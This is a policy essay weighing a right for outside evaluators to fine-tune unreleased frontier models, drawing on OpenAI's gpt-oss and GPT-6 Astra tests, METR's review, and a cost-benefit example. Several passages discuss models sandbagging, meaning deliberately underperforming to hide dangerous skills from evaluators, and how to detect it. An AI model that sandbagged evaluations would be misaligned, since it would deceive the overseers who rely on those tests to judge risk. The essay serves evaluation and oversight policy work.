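Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later looked for such testing in companies' public reports. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he concluded that only OpenAI had promised to test task-specific versions, and that there was limited evidence it had done so. One commenter, whose team started working on dangerous capability evaluations in 2022, recalled everyone agreeing then that evaluations would eventually include fine-tuning. Another pointed out that a model's most capable version does not yet exist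 at release, because people keep building better scaffolds for it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) narrowed the commitment. Evaluators should now approximate what the assumed attacker could get out of the model by using its highest settings, a version with a negligible refusal rate and the best available scaffolds. The framework mentions fine-tuning only as an example of matching the test to the attacker's access, "if the weights will be released".

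*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported Adler's criticism that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. This is largely right for closed models. Under the new framework, letting customers fine-tune a model can require a new assessment, but the framework does not require OpenAI to fine-tune the model for that assessment. It also calls for either an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or a conservative upper bound, and leaves the choice of method open.

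When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on legal compliance in May 2026, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

### What OpenAI reported doing

The gpt-oss study followed the 2025 rule because OpenAI planned to publish the weights. Wallace and colleagues worked on a near-final version, so the study is a documented case of a developer fine-tuning a model for hazardous skills before release. OpenAI had already tried the method on o4-mini, so it can evidently run such tests on closed models too, though its framework doesn't call for them.

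OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a much stronger closed model, reports scaffolding and prompting but no task-specific fine-tuning in the tests of hazardous capabilities. OpenAI acknowledges that fine-tuning, longer runs or other scaffolds could bring out more than its staff or outside partners saw, and it describes the results as a lower bound. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes running models at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". That can only mean the best score at the available settings, because maximum effort doesn't limit what further training could add.

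OpenAI used a helpful-only version of Astra for some biology tests but not for others. On the four tests for its High threshold, it reported scores for a version that refused some questions, then calculated a second score that counted every refusal as correct. On the 60-question test of tacit knowledge, Astra answered 38 questions correctly (63.33 per cent), and the adjustment raised its score to 54 (90 per cent). The threshold was 80 per cent, so whether Astra reached it depended on how OpenAI counted the 16 questions that Astra had not fully answered.

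Counting refusals as successes is cautious, but it does not measure what the model knows. Leaving out the 16 refused questions would give 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent. A helpful-only version could have attempted them. OpenAI did report helpful-only scores on most of the tests for its higher, Critical threshold, because it trains its models to refuse much of that work.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached Critical, and it reported no extra security training. Its experts gave the model source code, standard research tools and up to 64 sub-agents, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and, after 29 hours, had an exploit that worked on a build lacking some of the production protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release.

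### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has fine-tuned a closed model to test for dangerous capabilities at least once, in its 2024 tests of Claude 3. For Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's 2025 and 2026 models, it is unverified which dangerous capability tests used helpful-only versions and whether any used task-specific fine-tuning.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has a section on outside review of the company's risk reports, which covers the reviewers' selection, timing and access. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy requires such review only "in certain circumstances". Reviewing a report also differs from testing a model, since a reviewer could do it well without running the model.

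### The access evaluators received

The next table shows what OpenAI's documents and METR's review record about four outside assessments.

| Evaluator | Model | What the evaluator worked with | Task-specific fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | gpt-oss-120b | Draft paper, description of training data, transcripts from o4-mini | By OpenAI |
| SecureBio | gpt-oss-120b | The version OpenAI had fine-tuned | By OpenAI |
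| SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra | Pre-release and helpful-only versions, two versions with safeguards | None reported |
| Irregular | GPT-6 Astra | Astra in isolated environments without public internet access | None reported |

SecureBio's work on gpt-oss comes closest to outside testing with fine-tuning. OpenAI fine-tuned the model, and SecureBio tested it with its own methods, including manual attempts to obtain dangerous help. SecureBio could therefore assess the fine-tuned model independently, but not what different training would have achieved. A weakness in OpenAI's training data would have lowered SecureBio's results too.

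OpenAI gave SecureBio a helpful-only version of Astra and turned off its production classifiers (the separate filters that block harmful answers) for the capability tests. On tasks that involve reproducing published biological AI models, this version reached 83 per cent of the published performance, compared with 69 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, which tests the hacking abilities of AI systems, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. As far as OpenAI reports, both organisations found these large differences without training either model.

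Some evaluators have fine-tuned models that were already released. METR fine-tuned GPT-4, and AISI and its partners fine-tuned Llama, whose weights anyone can download. Lack of skill is therefore unlikely to be the only reason evaluators have not fine-tuned unreleased models.

It is unverified whether AISI, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) or the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has ever fine-tuned an unreleased model. AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments lists no fine-tuning techniques, but that is weak evidence about what its staff have done under confidential agreements.

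Under OpenAI's framework, the company will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and even then only "when available and feasible". The framework sets no minimum level of access for them.

### METR's review of the gpt-oss study

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised that independent parties would audit its evaluations, either by reproducing the findings or by reviewing the methodology. METR published a review of the gpt-oss study's methodology in October 2025. METR examined how OpenAI had trained the model to be dangerous, but doesn't mention having an opportunity to do any training itself.

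The draft paper METR received contained preliminary results for o4-mini rather than gpt-oss, and the transcripts came from o4-mini too. METR also received a detailed description of the training data and tasks. OpenAI then held a one-hour question session for METR and two other reviewers, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang.

OpenAI limited METR's advice to recommendations for better elicitation or additional tests. These had to bear on catastrophic risk and be feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed, such as a biology start-up that might retrain the model extensively and publish the result for others to build on.

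METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent:

| Urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check that the ProtocolQA scores are reliable | Fixed faults that had inflated scores and retested all models |
| Train on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted mistakes |
| Show how biology and cybersecurity scores change with more computing power at test time | Published this for one evaluation, by METR's account |
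| State the attacker's assumed computing power, expertise and data | Described them in the paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of skill | Published scores for a version with only its refusals removed |
| Publish clear criteria for High capability | Did not publish them |

Two of these changes affected what the study could show. One concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which o3, a model OpenAI considered close to the High threshold, had not beaten expert baselines. An inflated ProtocolQA score could have made a model appear to pass the last remaining test. The scores for the version without refusals matter even more, because readers need them to separate the effect of biology training from the effect of removing refusals.

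OpenAI reports adding charts of repeated attempts for both biology and cybersecurity, but METR found the requested chart for only one evaluation. METR still counted the recommendation to add the charts as implemented.

OpenAI's and METR's totals are also hard to match. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from all the reviewers and reported acting on 11, including nine of the 12 marked urgent. METR took the model card to mean that OpenAI had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but the entries in METR's table add up to eight. The missing one may be the request for High criteria, which METR classed as only partly addressed and left out of the eight, though neither organisation confirms this.

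### What stayed confidential

OpenAI told METR that it classifies models through a "holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised this again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning it had fixed them before seeing the results. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR could therefore judge whether the experiment was well designed, but not how close gpt-oss had come to a different classification.

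OpenAI has since published indicative thresholds for the individual biology tests used on Astra, but not a rule for combining them. In 2025, o3 beat the expert baselines on every biology test but ProtocolQA, and OpenAI placed it below High. In 2026, Astra passed the indicative thresholds on three of four tests, again missing only ProtocolQA, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. The sets of tests and some of the baselines had changed, so the two decisions may be consistent, but outsiders have no published rule to check them against.

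METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve its account before publication. METR reports that this did not change its conclusions, but it made one material edit at OpenAI's request. It removed a comparison of the draft and published papers from its discussion of the missing criteria, because OpenAI considers the contents of unpublished drafts confidential. Readers therefore don't know what difference METR saw between the two versions.

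In this case, evaluators lacked fine-tuning access only until OpenAI published the weights, two months before METR's review appeared. The release of a closed model doesn't let evaluators fine-tune it unless the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

### Where a missing test could have mattered

These documents record what companies and evaluators chose, or had permission, to publish. A developer may have run fine-tuning tests that it never reported. When nobody has run a test, the result can't be inferred from the public documents, which would be the same whether fine-tuning Astra produced a large gain or none.

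It is possible, though, to identify the decisions that a gain could have changed. Astra had already reached the top level in cybersecurity, so more training could not have raised its classification there. OpenAI was also already treating it as High in biology. The open question is whether fine-tuning would have taken it to Critical in biology, where OpenAI used four tests:

| What the model had to predict | Astra | Helpful-only version | Indicative threshold |
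|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a viral shell package | 0.528 | – | 0.600 |
| How mutations change a human protein's function | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Which coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How bacteria-infecting viruses and their hosts' plasmids evolve (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Removing refusals raised two scores slightly and lowered one, so refusals were probably not hiding much skill. It is unknown whether training would have helped more. The published fine-tuning studies use different units, so nobody can add a typical gain from them to these scores and see whether the total crosses a threshold. OpenAI also calls the thresholds preliminary.

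Fine-tuning may add less on the viral shell test than on the others. The test supplies 5,000 labelled examples and a programming environment, so Astra could build a specialised predictor from the data without any change to its own weights. There is even less evidence on AI self-improvement, where OpenAI placed Astra below High, because none of the studies discussed earlier measured a gain from fine-tuning in AI research.

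## Whether the gains justify a standard right to fine-tune

A standard right to fine-tune would require developers to let a qualified external evaluator train an unreleased model on data the evaluator chose. Evaluators would no longer have to negotiate that access for each model. The case for the right rests on four premises:

- Some plausible adversary could fine-tune the model.
- The gain could move a score across a capability threshold.
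- The developer's own fine-tuning is not reliable enough by itself.
- External evaluators could fine-tune the model well enough to learn something new.

All four claims are plausible for a model that scores just below a threshold and whose developer plans to publish the weights. The claims about adversaries and about crossing a threshold are hard to defend for a closed model that scores far below every threshold.

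### Advocates and sceptics

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They point out that models learn harmful knowledge from internet text, that developers then train them not to show it, and that a little further training can bring it back. An auditor who can fine-tune can look for these suppressed abilities directly. But much of this argument concerns safety training that others can undo, and a helpful-only model would give an evaluator much of the same information.

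Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning on custom data in the middle of their three access levels, which they call "clearly within reach for frontier AI companies today". In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler wants every leading company to test task-specific versions of its own models, which is a duty for developers rather than a right for outsiders. One commenter on his post went further, calling evaluations that never add fine-tuning "worse than useless".

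Clymer's essay for Redwood Research makes the most direct argument against needing the right, which is that prompting a helpful-only version of a model is enough if the model is unlikely to be sandbagging. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that querying is the minimum access for a useful audit, notes that it avoids some risks of deeper access, and raises the question of when an auditor needs more. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, supports outside assessment only "where appropriate".

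Not all evaluators ask for fine-tuning. In its published principles, SecureBio commits to requesting versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, and to telling readers when its access was inadequate. Its list of requests does not include fine-tuning. SecureBio may think fine-tuning is unnecessary, or may not expect to get it.

### Who could fine-tune the model

Outsiders can fine-tune a model if the developer publishes its weights or sells fine-tuning as a service. Charnock and colleagues report that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access when users can fine-tune the model.

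One objection is that many closed models have no fine-tuning service, so their users cannot fine-tune them. But someone who stole the weights could. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, describes the non-state attackers a developer might face as roughly equal to ten experienced security professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A company that could keep out such a team might still lose its weights to a government. Theft is only a possibility, though, so it should count for less than the certainty that outsiders can train a model whose weights are published.

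The developer's own staff can also train the model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that building and using powerful models inside a company can endanger the public before any release. This is a good reason to care about what a trained version could do, but it does little to justify giving evaluators fine-tuning access shortly before release. METR recommends more emphasis on earlier testing and better forecasting instead of more pre-deployment testing.

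Suspected sandbagging is a reason to fine-tune even if nobody else will ever train the model. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that supports stronger access for regulators, cites METR's preliminary test of OpenAI's o3. METR described the test's set-up as "not robust to sandbagging by the model".

Clymer lists three kinds of evidence against sandbagging that a developer could offer without fine-tuning. The model might be unable to think of sandbagging strategies when asked. Its scores might follow the trend of earlier, weaker models. Or it might do well on easy problems and badly on hard ones, as expected, with no odd failures on the dangerous tasks. All three become less convincing as models improve. A capable model can easily think of sandbagging strategies, and developers may have no reliable trend for a new kind of task.

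A fine-tuned score can also overstate present risk, but only if someone reads it as a forecast for the service as it stands. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that querying a system shows how it would behave in practice, whereas no customer of a closed service can use a version that an evaluator has trained to be dangerous. Customers can't use the helpful-only version either, but evaluators already test it to learn what would happen if the safeguards failed. A fine-tuned score similarly estimates what would happen if the weights leaked or the developer began selling fine-tuning.

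### Whether a gain could cross a threshold

Fine-tuning has mostly added about 10 points or less over a reasonable baseline, so it usually matters only when a score is already close to the threshold. Sceptics can fairly say that a helpful-only model with good tools captures most of the gain, but it matters more whether the remaining gain is enough to take the score past the threshold.

Developers usually weigh several test results together with threat models and safeguards, so fine-tuning is less likely to change their overall risk judgment than to push a single score over its threshold. However, the published gains come mostly from older or smaller models, and nobody has shown that fine-tuning a 2026 frontier model couldn't produce a much larger gain.

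### Whether the developer's own tests are enough

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared the elicitation methods that eight developers had reported for their recent models. Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned helpful-only versions of their models. Google DeepMind listed scaffolds, tools, repeated attempts and prompt engineering. The entries for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud all read "Not Mentioned". No entry listed task-specific fine-tuning, although OpenAI's reference to "custom post-training" could include it.

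Even when AI companies do test their models, their reports are often hard to interpret. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that companies rarely tested their models both with and without safeguards, and that the results they published were often too vague to guide policy.

Developers also have a conflict of interest, since a high score can oblige them to delay a release or pay for safeguards. They decide which training data to use, when to stop and which run to report, and a weak choice at any of these points lowers the score without anyone falsifying it. Charnock and colleagues argue that outside evaluators lack this conflict and make it harder for a company to publish only favourable runs.

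Developers that sign the EU code must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to each risk scenario, and the code lists fine-tuning among the suitable methods. A developer that expects attackers to fine-tune its model should therefore fine-tune it too. But the developer writes the scenario, so it can largely avoid fine-tuning by assuming an attacker who only writes prompts.

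Outsiders are valuable because they would make different choices and have less to lose from a high score. They would not necessarily be better at fine-tuning, since developers usually have better equipment.

### What evaluators could learn by training

An evaluator would run short of time first. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning needs carefully chosen code and settings, which developers often spend weeks or months testing. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. A right to fine-tune would be nearly useless on that schedule. The EU code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, and calls for adequate computing budgets and engineering support.

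Access to the developer's training code would save much of that time, and Casper and colleagues recommend giving auditors that access. But it would also make the evaluators depend on the developer's methods, and they could easily reproduce any fault in the code that weakened training.

The shortage of good example answers is harder to solve. Reinforcement learning avoids the need for them, but the middle access level that Charnock and colleagues propose might not allow it. That level includes training on custom data. Custom loss functions, which let evaluators specify what the training rewards or penalises, are part of the highest and most experimental level. Evaluators with middle-level access could therefore get the form of training that is least useful to them.

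The prospects also differ by subject. In cybersecurity, an evaluator could use reinforcement learning to train a model on thousands of automatically graded exercises. In biology, the same evaluator would need experts to write or grade the answers. Specialists may have knowledge the developer lacks, such as unpublished laboratory experience, and a government institute may have classified material. The Frontier Model Forum lists supplementing a developer's expertise as one use of third-party assessment.

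An evaluator who raises a model's score by fine-tuning it has shown that the model can score that high. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence of what the model can do, and if a company cites it as proof of safety, the right to fine-tune could lead to worse decisions.

### A decision example

Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model scores at least 50 out of 100 on a dangerous capability test, and the best score from a helpful-only version with good scaffolding is 46. These numbers are invented.

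An evaluator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that fine-tuning would add nothing, a 30 per cent chance that it would add 3 points, a 20 per cent chance of 6 points, a 15 per cent chance of 10 points and a 5 per cent chance of 20 points. The model needs at least 4 more points to reach the threshold, so the chance that fine-tuning would get it there is 20 + 15 + 5 = 40 per cent.

A gain of that size changes the verdict only if the other premises hold as well. Suppose that the developer plans to publish the weights, so adversaries can certainly train the model. If the gain exists, there is a 50 per cent chance that the developer's own tests missed it. If they did, there is a 50 per cent chance that the evaluator finds it. The chance that outside fine-tuning corrects a wrong verdict is then

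1 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1

or 10 per cent. Say that a wrong verdict costs 100 million dollars in expected harm, after subtracting what the safeguards would have cost. The right is then worth 10 million dollars for this model, to set against the cost of access:

| Cost of access | Millions of dollars (invented) |
|---|---|
| Computing time | 0.8 |
| Staff at the developer and the evaluator | 0.9 |
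| Delay to the release | 0.5 |
| Security and legal work, including the risk of a leak | 0.8 |
| Total | 3.0 |

Access is worthwhile here, and would be at any chance above 3 per cent. The next table repeats the calculation for other starting scores. Its last two columns cover a closed model with no fine-tuning service, where there is only a 5 per cent chance that someone steals the weights and trains the model.

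| Best score without fine-tuning | Chance that the gain reaches 50 | Value, open weights | Value, closed model | Value, closed model, if a wrong verdict costs $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 70% | $17.5m | $0.9m | $8.8m |
| 46 | 40% | $10.0m | $0.5m | $5.0m |
| 42 | 20% | $5.0m | $0.3m | $2.5m |
| 35 | 5% | $1.3m | $0.1m | $0.6m |
| 25 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55 | Already above | 0 | 0 | 0 |

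For the open model, access is worth its cost when the score is up to 8 points below the threshold, but not when it is 15 points below. For the closed model, access is worth 3 million dollars only if a wrong verdict costs far more than assumed. The zero at a score of 25 follows from assuming that no gain exceeds 20 points. With catastrophic stakes, even a small chance of a larger gain could reverse the result in that row, and published studies constrain that chance less than any other number here.

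The cost of access also rises with the stakes, because a trained copy would do more damage if it leaked. Suppose 0.2 million dollars of the security entry represents a 0.2 per cent chance of a leak costing 100 million. If a leak and a wrong verdict each cost 1 billion, the expected cost of a leak rises to 2 million and the total cost of access to 4.8 million. Access to the closed model is then clearly worthwhile at a score of 49 but only just at 46.

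The size of the security risk is disputed. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator's custom datasets, or methods for getting past safeguards, could help attackers if they leaked, but think existing precautions can handle the risks of middle-level access. Casper and colleagues describe three precautions: evaluators can work through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, work on site in a secure room, or sign contracts with penalties for disclosure. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors from about 80 countries visit nuclear facilities. They also argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a rival, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

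*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the British think tank RUSI, recommends, among other things, not letting security concerns impede safety-critical work. The paper draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, some of them from frontier labs. This recommendation is sound if it means weighing security risks against the benefits of access instead of treating any risk as decisive, but not if it means ignoring a real risk of leaks.

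The right could be less valuable than the table suggests, partly because training may raise the test score without raising real skill, and so trigger unnecessary safeguards. If those safeguards cost 20 million dollars and there is a 10 per cent chance that training triggers them needlessly, the net value at a score of 46 falls from 7 million dollars to 5 million.

A cheaper alternative is a safety margin: the developer could skip outside fine-tuning and treat any model within 10 points of the threshold as if it had crossed. At a score of 46, this avoids every wrong verdict that the developer's tests would have missed, which is worth 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20 million dollars. It also imposes needless safeguards 60 per cent of the time, at an expected cost of 12 million. The net value is 8 million, better than fine-tuning. But outside fine-tuning is most useful when needless safeguards are expensive.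 If they cost 40 million, as they might when they mean withholding an open model, the margin loses 4 million while fine-tuning still gains 3 million.

The developer and the evaluator would pay most of the 3 million dollars, while the public would bear most of the harm from a wrong verdict. A developer could therefore refuse access even when the benefit to society is well worth the cost, and Casper and colleagues expect companies to limit access unless the law requires it. This is the main reason to want a right instead of relying on voluntary agreements.

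### Four arrangements compared

The evaluator does not have to run the training to benefit from it. The table compares four arrangements by the problems each would detect.

| Problem | Helpful-only model alone | Review of the developer's fine-tuning | Developer trains to the evaluator's specification | Evaluator trains directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals hide a skill | Yes | Only if the developer tested for it | Yes | Yes |
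| The model deliberately hides a skill | Sometimes | Only if the developer's training exposed it | Often | Often |
| The developer left a subject out of its training data | No | Evaluator may notice but cannot measure the effect | Yes | Yes, with good enough data |
| A fault in the developer's code weakened the training | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, if the evaluator uses different code |

A helpful-only model requires the fewest resources of the options and probably gives most of the information when a model is far from a threshold. The EU code already calls for signatories to give their evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. Testing this version cannot show how far an attacker could get by training the model, and the experiments on underperforming models showed that removing refusals may not reveal other hidden skills.

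Reviewing the developer's fine-tuning costs little more and uses the developer's superior equipment. METR's review of gpt-oss led OpenAI to fix a test with inflated scores and add training data. But a reviewer can only assess what the developer discloses. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations that covers what the tests measure, how developers run them and how the results affect decisions. This would help a reviewer see that a subject was missing from the training data, but not how much the omission mattered.

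A developer can fill that gap by training the model to an evaluator's specification. The evaluator chooses the data and the stopping rule, the developer's engineers run the training, and the evaluator tests the result on questions the developer has never seen. Casper and colleagues describe a related proposal, a flexible query interface. Auditors would develop their method on mock versions of the model and data, then submit it to run on the real ones. The weights would never leave the company, and the evaluator would not need a large computing cluster.

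This arrangement would need a check on the developer's effort, since outsiders couldn't see whether the developer had made little effort in training. One option, borrowed from the password-locked experiments, is for someone outside the training team to hide a harmless skill in a copy of the model. The evaluator could then test whether the developer's training recovers it. If it didn't, the method would be too weak to support a reassuring result.

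It also requires evaluators to hand over their training data. SecureBio does not allow companies to train on any part of its evaluations, so it would have to write separate material for fine-tuning. A government institute with classified data might be unable to share anything.

Direct fine-tuning suits those cases better and lets an evaluator try many datasets and settings without going through the developer's staff each time. It doesn't fully protect the data, because the model would usually remain on the developer's servers. The EU code partly addresses this by barring signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of external test runs without the evaluators' permission.

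For a closed model, having the developer run the fine-tuning would probably provide most of the benefit with less security risk. Direct fine-tuning by the evaluator is worth the extra risk when the evaluator holds data it cannot share, or has reason to doubt that the developer will train the model properly.

### A universal right or a triggered one

A universal right would apply to every frontier model. It would be simple, nobody could avoid it by arguing over a score, and the secure systems would always be ready. But it would use scarce effort on models whose verdict is already clear. In the example, fine-tuning could not change the verdict for a model that scores 25 or 55. According to the UK AI Security Institute, participants at a meeting on evaluations noted that evaluators have limited money, people and time, and have to choose what to prioritise.

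Most published proposals already make deeper access depend on the circumstances. Charnock and colleagues suggest their middle level of access for releases with significant increases in capability, and simple querying for minor updates. The EU code lets signatories skip external evaluation for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment.

The EU's AI Act also makes regulators' access conditional. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies the access that the Commission can demand, including the weights and every level of access that the company's employees have. It does not mention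 fine-tuning but seems to cover it, since some employees of any developer can fine-tune its models. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and require the company to turn off logging.

This is a regulator's power, however, and an evaluator such as METR or SecureBio could use it only if the Commission appointed it. A right for evaluators could work in a similar way, with access triggered by any of the following:

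- The developer plans to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model.
- The best helpful-only score is within a set distance of a threshold.
- The model's scores show signs of sandbagging.

The distance could come from a calculation like the one above, and it should be larger when a wrong decision would do more harm. For open-weight models, evaluators must have the right to fine-tune before release. The right might still exclude small open-weight models that score far below every threshold, since fine-tuning is very unlikely to change the decision about them.

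If the developer measures the score that triggers the right to fine-tune, it has a reason to elicit the model badly, so the evaluator should run that test on a helpful-only version. A model that hides its skill well would set off none of the three triggers, because it would score far below the threshold and show nothing suspicious. Fine-tuning a small random sample of the models that set off no trigger would give some protection against this and cost much less than fine-tuning them all.

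Disputes could also use up the time available for testing. Casper and colleagues suggest letting developers object to a particular request and have someone adjudicate the objection. If the right lasts a few weeks before release, the adjudicator would have to decide within days. The contracts, background checks and secure interface would need to be in place before anyone knew whether a trigger applied, so a triggered right would still have some of the fixed costs of a universal one.
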